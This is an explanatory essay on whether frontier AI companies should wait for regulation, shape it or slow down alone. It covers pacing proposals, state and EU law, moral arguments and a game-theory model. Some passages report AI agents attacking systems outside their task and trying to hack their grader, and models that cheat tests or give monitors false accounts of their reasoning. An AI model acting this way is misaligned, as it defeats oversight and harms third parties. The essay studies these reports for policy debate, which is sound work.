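# Should frontier AI developers shape regulation or wait for it, and could leading firms bring about international rules?

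## What choices does an AI developer have about regulation?

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable yet built. The four biggest in 2026 are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind; and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which Elon Musk heads. They improve their models largely by scaling, which means putting more computing power, data and research effort into each new generation. The models now do part of that research, which has sped up progress.

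The people who run these companies also describe the technology as dangerous. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is among the most outspoken. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he lists loss of control over AI systems, their use in cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption, and says that commercial rivalry can make all of these worse. The companies ask governments for rules while they continue building the technology. People have disagreed for several years about whether that position is defensible and whether a leading firm could turn its lead into binding rules.

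In an early and well-known request for regulation, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a subcommittee of the US Senate's Judiciary Committee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capability. He testified on 16 May 2023, less than six months after the release of ChatGPT. The agency would hold developers to safety standards and could revoke licences, and independent auditors would check compliance. Congress did not create such an agency. Within a week of testifying, Altman went further in a blog post, which Prakash (2023) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google's Sundar Pichai are now begging governments*. He foresaw the need for something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with authority to inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict deployment.

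That month, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, expected early government rules to be too restrictive and preferred "an agreement among the key players". Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had just left Google, thought companies should not scale further until they understood whether they could control the result.

### Four courses of action

Altman, Schmidt and Hinton recommended different things to the same few companies. A company that ignores all three has, by default, a policy of waiting for regulation.

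A developer can wait for rules and comply with them, as most firms do with most regulation. It treats current law as its limit, builds up to that limit, and leaves judgement about the risk to governments. This approach has the advantage of keeping private companies out of public policy, but AI can develop faster than the law. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a US foreign policy institute, Leicht observes that AI development is breaking away from government oversight and even from the companies' internal safety measures. Where the law lags, a company that only complies has no outside limit on the newest and least understood part of its work.

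A developer can instead help shape the rules by testifying, drafting bills, paying for campaigns or lobbying against proposals it dislikes. In June 2026 Anthropic released a legislative proposal on testing frontier models and a policy framework on job losses, and Amodei promised substantial financial backing. The case for letting developers take part is that they know things about their models that legislators do not. The worry is regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own.

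Hinton's advice amounts to unilateral restraint, a limit that one developer puts on itself whatever its rivals do. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI said it would slow development of its model Astra because of cybersecurity concerns. A developer can do this without anyone's consent, but it puts itself at a disadvantage while its rivals carry on. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic has gone back and forth on whether slowing down alone is worthwhile.

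Joint limits are meant to solve that problem. The usual instrument is a conditional commitment, a promise to accept a limit if named others accept it too. The others may be rival companies or, through governments, rival countries. According to Leicht, the companies in such a deal would need a way to check compliance and a shared standard for "paced" development. It is not obvious whether that standard should be based on what models can do, how much computing power goes into research, or something else. Government would then have to remove legal barriers to coordination, bind any company that stayed out, and eventually extend the arrangement to other countries. Leicht thinks the risk would be almost as high as before if a single major developer remained outside the deal, and Singer warns that the science of verification is still young.

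A company can follow several of these courses at once. On 30 November 2026 Amodei asked for a federal law that would include a waiting period, a fixed time during which a new model may not help to build more capable ones. Anthropic also adopted a waiting period of its own. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), citing a Reuters report, says that Anthropic's period lasts 14 days, whereas Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. Anthropic's voluntary wait is therefore about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it would accept if the law bound everybody, which gives a rough idea of how much the company thinks competition matters.

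The courses can help or hinder each other. A company that already lets outsiders inspect its work can show rivals and legislators what inspection involves. But a company that promises to slow down if its rivals do has a reason to keep going for as long as they refuse.

### The calls of autumn 2026

Two developments led Amodei to call for a slowdown. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems had become better at building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the program that graded their performance. The incident hurt nobody and did minimal damage,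 but Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the entire internet.

The public was already alarmed. An Anthropic employee had resigned that week, publicly warning of disaster. By Singer's count, nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement asking for tools to pace automated AI development.

Amodei published the essay on the morning of Saturday 12 September. Its central word is "pacing", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. In Amodei's account companies would go on training models, but would take adequate time to align them (to make their behaviour match what people intend) and to safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

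1. Every frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei's precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once and called on governments to require it of the others.
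2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult, so it needs government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

The steps depend on one another more than their loose ordering suggests. Without evaluators, nobody could check a promise to pace development. Amodei also argues that if democracies slow down by more than the lead US companies hold over Chinese ones, the Chinese projects will pull ahead. The second step can therefore gain only as much time as that lead allows, unless China takes part in the third.

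Amodei also argues that a slowdown makes sense in 2026 although it did not in 2023, when a well-known open letter called for a pause. In Amodei's view, the earlier models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones, and studying them for that purpose was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The models of 2026 can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have something to study, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Hinton's 2023 demand rests on a different premise, that a company should not build what it does not yet know how to control, and the bacteria comparison does not rebut it.

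*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the other leading developers responded the same day. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed at half past twelve that the industry needed to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said in the evening that the direction was correct and the details needed working through. Altman added that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access, but Berkowitz's two reports mention no specific commitment by Musk or Hassabis.

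Critics objected just as quickly. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official and technology investor, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for government, and said that if they did not, it would show that the plan was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season manoeuvre. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thought the plan would concentrate power in Anthropic. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering", though Singer thinks its position may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. President Trump showed no interest in pacing, and Leicht thought Congress was unlikely to act in time.

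The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September and asked again on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined federal legislation and restated the three steps. The last step now named China and paired talks on safety with "holding the line on export controls", the US restrictions on selling advanced chips. Anthropic had also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

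OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* appeared the same day under the names of Altman and the company's co-founder Greg Brockman. It gives the belief that AI should empower people and leave them in control as the reason both to keep building and to limit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Altman and Brockman propose evolving limits on how smart such systems become relative to people, and say developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary under the same title, reads this as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, since a duty to demonstrate safeguards would be a real constraint if an outside body judged the demonstration, though Downes would have a point if the developers judged it themselves.

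Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, wrote that the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay had brought no new laws and no real enforcement, while models grew more powerful by the day.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union and California already have laws in force that apply to frontier models, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

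The EU's AI Act grants the strongest powers. It regulates providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, and places extra duties on providers of the most advanced ones. Article 51 presumes that a model is in this advanced group if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). Providers must tell the European Commission when they know they are developing such a model, and must assess and mitigate its systemic risks. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them, require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

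A later package of amendments postponed the Act's separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), but it did not change the powers over general-purpose models. There may be too few staff to use those powers, however. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, which found the projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising these models by 2030.

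California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an online archive of AI laws, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the European figure. A business that only uses someone else's model is not a frontier developer. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

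All frontier developers must publish a basic report when they release a new model and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and they may not retaliate against safety staff who disclose serious dangers. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they identify dangerous capabilities, what they do about them, how they use outside assessors and how they handle risks from models they use only internally.

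The duty to follow the framework makes a company's promises legally enforceable. A large developer that breaks its published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general may seek. But the company writes the framework itself and can revise it, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty per violation is also small, at 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold and less for the leading developers, which are far larger. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the bill as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

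New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, and in March 2026 signed amendments that align it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law and much the same publication requirements. It is stricter in places, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents and penalties that rise to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and may write further reporting rules. Large developers will fund the office and file ownership details with it.

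The United States has no federal statute on frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that an executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. Federal preemption, a federal law or order that blocks states from making or enforcing their own rules, could remove existing American rules before Congress replaces them. SB 53 provides that it yields to preemption. The federal government can still act without a statute on frontier models. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) notes that in June 2026 two of the most capable American models went offline worldwide for 18 days because of the US government.

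Neither state law caps how capable a model may become or how fast a developer may scale. The EU can order a company to correct a particular model, but its law sets no general limit on the pace of scaling either. A developer could comply with all three laws and keep scaling as fast as its money and computing power allowed.

### The dispute in brief

The deferral objection is that AI leaders who ask for regulation while scaling up their models are shifting a responsibility they could meet themselves onto governments. No law requires a company to train its next model, so a company that believes its own warnings could slow down without waiting for legislation.

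According to the leverage argument, a leading AI firm can and should use its position to bring about binding rules, including international ones. If it stopped development alone, its rivals would be free to continue, but while it stays in the lead it can press competitors and governments to accept limits that apply to everyone.

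## Are leaders who ask for rules while scaling up avoiding their own responsibility?

The deferral objection starts from an ordinary thought, that people who believe their work endangers others should not need a law to make them careful. As an argument it has four premises:

1. The leader of an AI company believes that scaling its models puts other people at serious risk.
2. The company can reduce that risk by holding back.
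3. It can do so at a cost it can reasonably bear.
4. Anyone who can reduce a serious risk that they impose on others, at a bearable cost, should do so without waiting for someone to compel them.

It follows that the company should hold back now, whatever legislators do. A leader could still ask for regulation while holding back, since the complaint is only against asking instead of holding back.

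### Who has made the charge

In 2023 Maria Eitel, who used to run corporate responsibility at Nike, wrote in Project Syndicate's *Corporate Responsibility in the Age of AI* that AI developers' calls for regulation came across "largely as public-relations campaigns and corporate stall tactics". Legislation takes years, so a company that asks for it can look responsible while gaining time to build.

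David Sacks made the charge more bluntly in September 2026. Sacks co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers and was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March. Constantin reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026) that Sacks told the two companies they were the frontier, so the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He rejected two other things they wanted: an antitrust waiver, which he said would let them "form a cartel", and an approval process that would override product liability. In a Bloomberg interview on 14 September, reported in Chinese by iFeng (2026), he said that making products safe was a company's basic obligation and that the companies seemed to be bargaining with it. He would accept some rules on transparency and audits, provided the auditors were truly independent.

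Companies that meet Sacks's demand by agreeing with rivals not to build something may violate antitrust law. AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to slow down together, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Without an antitrust waiver, a company can safely meet the demand only by acting alone.

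Sacks also does not believe the warnings. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he suggests that fears of AI harming people are overblown and says "this is becoming a panic". He is therefore arguing from the leaders' beliefs rather than his own: they should slow down if they mean what they say, and stop alarming people if they don't. That is a fair way to argue, and his dislike of regulation does not weaken the objection.

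Some of the companies' own staff believe the warnings. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to them, many employees no longer think the companies can safely release their strongest models. Some insiders expect to find a technical fix, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. One worry is that training by trial and error rewards models for passing tests, so more capable models get better at cheating on them. Another is that the most advanced models have hidden their reasoning or given human monitors a false account of it. Researchers and employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

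These people see much of the same evidence as the executives, so their objection is hard to attribute to ignorance. But Mills's sources are anonymous, and their accounts don't show how common the wish to stop training is. Anthropic told Mills that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay its releases.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, accused OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and dozens of others of hypocrisy for warning of AI-enabled cyberattacks while fighting to weaken or block safeguards (*Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*). Public Citizen and three other nonprofits later sued, asking a San Francisco court on 12 November 2026 to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

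The plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices. They say the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property such as computer systems. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) explains that this would make the companies' conduct a public nuisance. The plaintiffs also say the threat has forced them to divert resources from other planned work.

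The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) takes much of its evidence from the defendants' own statements. It quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", though great companies would come first. It also cites Amodei's 2025 estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and Musk's talk of "civilization destruction". The plaintiffs accept these warnings as true and use them to show that the companies know their work is dangerous. If a court agrees, executives will have a reason to say less about risk in public, which would be a loss to everyone else.

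The plaintiffs also cite Anthropic's share-offering documents, in which the company warns that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could underwrite. This is a problem for Sacks, who wants to rely on product liability instead of an approval process. A company can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of damages stops growing once the possible harm exceeds its assets. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. From 9 December 2026 the EU will apply strict liability to standalone software, so victims there will not have to prove negligence, but they will still go without full compensation if the company cannot pay.

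### Does the company's own scaling add to the risk?

The executives' warnings do not quite establish the first premise. Amodei's 25 percent is an estimate of the risk from AI as a whole, while the objection is about how much risk Anthropic adds by scaling rather than holding back. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe were 25 percent with Anthropic at the frontier and 27 percent without it. Amodei could then believe his own warnings and still think that Anthropic protects people. If the chance were instead 24 percent without Anthropic, the company would be adding one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe for everyone alive, which would be very hard to justify by its profits.

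Amodei believes that Anthropic lowers the risk from AI. In his November essay he argues that the risk depends on how carefully people build the technology, so it isn't like a roll of dice with fixed odds. A careful developer can publish safety methods for others to copy and give the public detailed analyses of risk. But he also says that being ahead "accelerates the field", which gives everyone less time to make the technology safe. His belief therefore depends on the benefits of careful development outweighing the harm of acceleration, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in concluding that they do.

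He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders cannot tell when a private belief has changed, so this promise would be firmer if Anthropic named a test result or a probability that would make it stop.

### If we don't build it, someone else will

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that declining to build AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". How much one company's restraint would change depends partly on facts about rivals, money and chips. The moral question is whether a company has an excuse for building AI if a rival would otherwise take its place.

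Bernard Williams gave the classic example in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, opposes chemical and biological weapons but hears of a job in a laboratory that develops them. If he refuses it, a more zealous chemist will take it and push the research harder. Someone who looks only at outcomes would tell George to take the job. Williams objected that this ignores the special responsibility each person has for what they do themselves, beyond what others will do if they refuse. Amodei's position is close to that of a George who took the job. A researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic made the opposite choice shortly before the September essay. According to Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, the researcher quit the industry, saying that the people building AI privately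 believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), an article about climate change, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong takes almost exactly the position on driving that AI companies take on scaling. He asks whether it is wrong to drive a gas-guzzling car just for fun. He argues that global warming will happen whether or not he drives, and that his drive alone would not cause it. He considers many moral principles and finds none that forbids the drive. He puts the main duty on governments, since they can make a difference, and says individuals should press them to act. He concludes that it is better to enjoy the drive while working for a law against it than to stay at home and do nothing politically.

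Critics disputed the claim that a Sunday drive does no harm. John Nolt estimated in 2011 that an average American's lifetime emissions cause serious suffering or death for one or two people. Avram Hiller, also in 2011, divided that harm among individual acts and concluded that the drive does about as much expected harm as ruining someone's afternoon. On this view, contributing a tiny share of an enormous harm can still be a significant wrong.

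Sinnott-Armstrong's defence is even weaker for an AI company. His driver is one of hundreds of millions, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models. He also discusses a case in which five people are already pushing a car off a cliff with a passenger locked inside, although three would be enough. A sixth person who joins in changes nothing, but he still counts their push as a cause of the death, because they intend harm and because most people would not do the same. AI companies do not intend harm, but hardly anyone trains frontier models, so the second reason would make their training a cause of any resulting harm even if a rival were ready to take their place.

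The replacement reply is therefore strongest when the rival would be worse. If an equally careful company would take the leader's place, the total danger is the same when the leader stays, and the leader has only kept the profits. If a reckless company would, the leader might make other people less safe by stepping aside. A leader who relies on this reply has to show which rival would gain, by how much, and why it would be more dangerous.

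### The value of a seat at the table

A company that holds back might also lose influence over safety and policy, which would partly harm the public. Amodei describes in his November essay how that influence works. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

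Amodei says that this works best for the leading company, but adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent for a company that is behind. His reasoning therefore supports staying near the front much more than it supports setting the pace. A company could let a rival release first, or train its next model some months later, and keep much of its influence.

The larger problem is that every leader can reason this way. Goertzel recalls that Musk, alarmed in 2014 by Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, then tried to build such AI and control as much of it as he could. If each company believes it is the most careful, all of them scale up, and at most one of them is right. A company's argument that scaling up gives it influence therefore deserves little weight unless it has a record of using that influence. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or a large part of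 its commercial lead for its mission, which is the right kind of evidence if outsiders can check it.

### Does anyone owe more than a fair share?

A company may also say that it will do its part when others do theirs. Liam Murphy developed a principle of this kind in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), arguing that the duty to help others never requires a person to sacrifice more than they would have to if everyone did their share.

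Suppose a law made every developer wait 75 days before using a new model to help build the next. Each developer's loss would be modest, because no competitor could use those days to get ahead. A company that waited 75 days alone would lose much more, and Murphy's principle would not require it to. But even if others did nothing, the company would still owe a shorter wait, long enough that it lost about as much as it would have under the law. Anthropic has a 14-day waiting period and wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. That is at least the right sort of response, though outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic loses as much by waiting 14 days alone as it would under the law.

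Murphy's principle is about helping people, and it is much less convincing as a limit on the duty not to harm them. A factory owner who dumps waste in a river cannot excuse it by pointing to other factories that do the same. Torres (2026) objects in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* that AI companies deploy extremely dangerous technologies without the people's consent. If scaling imposes a danger on people who never agreed to it, the company is more like the polluter than like someone who gives too little to charity. If Amodei is right that Anthropic's work lowers the total danger, the company is more like a helper, and Murphy's limit applies. The appeal to fair shares therefore depends on the same disputed belief about the company's effect on the risk.

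OpenAI has made a version of this reply while also limiting its own development. Florida's attorney general sued the company in June 2026, and in September asked the judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. According to Claims Journal, a spokesperson then said OpenAI wanted policies for the entire industry and "not just one company". He also said the company had already paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had added more safeguards.

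Baylor Johnson argued in 2003 that when many people are using up a shared resource, their duty is to work for a collective agreement, because restraint by one person achieves little. Marion Hourdequin replied in 2010 that integrity requires more. People who urge others to accept a limit have a reason to follow it themselves, and doing so helps persuade the others. Hourdequin's view seems right for AI leaders too. On that view, a company should show some restraint now but need not leave the field.

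### The rich campaigner for higher taxes

Advocates of higher taxes hear a similar complaint. When the investor Warren Buffett asked Congress in 2011 to raise taxes on the very rich, opponents told him to write the government a cheque. Campaigners who pay only the tax they owe have a good defence. They are asking for a rule that binds all rich people, and a single gift would barely change the public finances while leaving the giver worse off than equally rich people who gave nothing. The philosopher G. A. Cohen was less easily satisfied, and asked in *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000) why people who think inequality unjust should wait for the state before giving away some of their own wealth.

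Part of the defence holds for AI. A company can coherently ask for a general rule before living by it, and one that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to competitors. But the comparison fails in the period before the rule exists. A rich person who keeps some money leaves the treasury no poorer than it was, and a legislature can collect the tax the following year. A company that trains a stronger model may create a new danger, which could lead to a catastrophe that no later law can reverse. It may also spur its rivals on, leaving less time to legislate.

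A closer comparison would be a factory owner who lobbies for a pollution limit while expanding the plant. The owner would deserve credit for the lobbying, but the neighbours would still want to know why the expansion could not wait.

Altman has conceded part of this, writing on 14 September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before beginning (Constantin, *Sam Altman*, 2026). OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, before any training run that it expects to "significantly increase capability". Altman said that older company frameworks had mainly covered the release of finished models and left out what happens during development. The change adds a check before OpenAI scales up, but it will not restrain the company much if nobody outside can reject the safety case.

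### Telling a sincere call from cheap talk

On 10 September, two days before Amodei's first essay, the journalist Alex Shultz published *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down* (2026). Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it, so an insincere speaker can send it as easily as a sincere one. Observers learn more from actions that require a sacrifice, and a little algebra shows how large the sacrifice has to be.

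A company that delays a model loses profit but benefits from looking responsible. An insincere company places no value on making the world safer, so it will delay only if the reputational benefit exceeds the lost profit. A sincere company does value making the world safer, so it will accept a larger loss, up to the sum of that value and the reputational benefit. A delay therefore distinguishes the two only when the lost profit falls between the reputational benefit and that sum. Both companies would accept a shorter delay, so it is little evidence of sincerity.

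In September 2026 *B* was probably large. Berkowitz thought that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Senator Bernie Sanders, for instance, wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. An announcement alone was therefore weak evidence. Four days after Amodei's essay, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that nobody involved had named a model that would be delayed as a result.

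By December, OpenAI had paused its most ambitious training, and Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and the start of training for its next model, as VandeHei and Allen note. These delays set the companies back, but they have to be judged against what the companies would have done anyway. OpenAI announced its pause while Florida was asking a judge for something stricter, so its lawyers might have recommended a pause whatever its executives believed. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks became public within weeks of the nonprofits' lawsuit, so the same doubt applies. Six weeks is also short enough that the gain in reputation might make up for the loss.

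A published conditional commitment is another good sign, provided it is precise. A company might promise to delay all training runs above a stated size for six months once three named rivals make the same promise and outside evaluators can check them all. The company gives up little while the rivals refuse, but they know exactly what would bring about a slowdown, and if they accept and the company backs out, it will have publicly broken its promise. The conditions have to be ones that others might actually meet. Goertzel calls Amodei's slowdown "precalculatedly abortive", meaning bound to fail from the start, and a company that wanted its promise to fail could make it depend on a government that was sure to refuse.

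Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that Altman and Brockman want other labs to agree to the capability limits they proposed in November. That invitation would become a conditional commitment only if OpenAI said which limit it would accept and which companies would have to join.

Support for a specific bill is harder to fake than support for regulation in general. A company that favours regulation in principle can still find fault with every bill. Once it endorses a particular bill, the public can see whether it spends money on the bill, whether it asks for amendments that would weaken it, and whether it still supports it when passage looks likely. Amodei's November essay sets out five principles for legislation, covering risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. These are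 more specific than a general appeal, but he could still oppose almost any bill that Congress might write without contradicting them.

### The money at stake

Anthropic went public on the Nasdaq in November 2026, between Amodei's two essays. Its executives now answer to shareholders who bought in the hope of growth, and they can see how the share price reacts to any delay the same day. In September, Altman had said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. Postponing an offering delays a large reward for staff and investors, so it is some evidence of sincerity, but weaker evidence than a halt in training, since a private company can scale just as fast.

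Investors can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of its share offering documents, so lawyers tend to include every danger they can think of. Anthropic's passage about insurers is therefore poor evidence of how likely its executives think a catastrophe is. But it shows that the company considered the danger serious enough to disclose to investors, which makes it harder to dismiss the same warnings elsewhere as marketing.

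Duties to shareholders are a weak excuse for scaling. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's operating company. Delaware law requires directors of such corporations to balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public benefit and the interests of people its conduct affects. They therefore have more legal room than directors of an ordinary company to accept lower profits for the sake of safety.

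Leaders with a conflict of interest can still be sincere, and their beliefs can still be true. Goertzel explains Amodei's call partly by "civilized self-deception", which is more plausible than a plot. Someone who has spent years building a company will easily believe that rivals would be worse, that influence depends on staying ahead, and that a longer delay would do too much harm. Each of these beliefs also favours further scaling, so the company should publish its reasons for them and let people who own none of its shares judge whether they are sound.

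## What can one developer achieve by slowing down alone?

The deferral objection assumes that a company can reduce the danger by holding back. Whether it can depends on how rivals respond, and a simple game shows why they might or might not hold back too.

### A game for two developers

Two developers each choose to pace or race without knowing the other's choice. The numbers show how good each outcome is for one company, counting its profits and its own interest in avoiding a catastrophe. The same numbers apply to its rival.

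| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company paces | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

Both companies do best if both pace, which is worth 4 to each, but a company that paces while its rival races gets nothing. A company that races gets 3 if its rival paces and 2 if its rival also races. If *p* is the probability that the rival paces, pacing is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pacing is therefore the better choice only if *p* is above 2/3. If each company puts the chance at 60 percent, pacing is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so both will race even though both would like to slow down.

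Economists call this an assurance game, because each company will pace if it is confident enough that the other will too. One developer can achieve a lot in this game by moving first. If it slows down openly, and in a way it cannot quickly reverse, its rival no longer has to guess what it will do. The rival then gets 4 for pacing and 3 for racing, so it paces.

If the reward for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the winner will take most of the market, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. That is more than the 4*p* from pacing at any probability. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Assurance doesn't help, because a company that knows its rival will pace still gets 5 by racing and only 4 by pacing. A company that slows down first gets 0, while its rival gets 5.

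A law can change that by penalizing racing. With a penalty of 3, racing yields 2 if the rival paces and −1 if the rival races, while pacing yields 4 and 0, so both companies pace whatever they expect of each other. A smaller penalty also helps. At 1.5, pacing is the better choice once *p* exceeds 1/2, which turns the dilemma back into an assurance game, where promises and inspections can influence what the companies do. But the penalty has to be large compared with the rewards of winning, and California's maximum of $1 million per violation is tiny by that standard. It also has to apply to both companies. If only one faced the penalty of 3, that company would pace, and the other would race and get 5.

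The game omits several features of the real situation. There are four big developers, and if one racing rival is enough to spoil the result, a company whose three rivals decide independently needs to be about 87 percent sure that each will slow down too. Real companies can also slow down by degrees, start from unequal positions, and watch each other over many months. The payoffs count only the companies' gains and losses, so a result that suits both of them could still be terrible for the public.

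### What would make a rival cooperate?

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, worked through the general case while all three were at OpenAI. They count a company as cooperating if it invests enough in safety, so rivals could cooperate and still compete over capabilities. Write *a* for a company's payoff when both cooperate, *b* when it cooperates alone, *c* when it exploits a rival that cooperates, and *d* when neither does. Cooperating is rational if

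*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

A company is therefore more likely to cooperate when it trusts its rival more, gains more from mutual cooperation, loses less from cooperating alone, gains less from exploiting others, or loses more when nobody cooperates. With the original payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 2, changing any one payoff by a point in the direction that favors cooperation lowers the trust a company needs from 2/3 to 1/2. A developer that wants its rivals to slow down too can work on their incentives as well as their trust.

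When a company shows that it trusts or distrusts a rival, it gives the rival a reason to do the same. Askell and colleagues therefore emphasize transparency about what a company intends and does. They also explain that drug companies benefit from being early too, but usually don't sacrifice safety for speed, since regulators, courts and customers make unsafe products expensive. They thought these pressures were weaker for AI, because customers cannot judge a model's safety, much of the harm falls on people who never bought it, and a disaster could cause more damage than a company could pay for.

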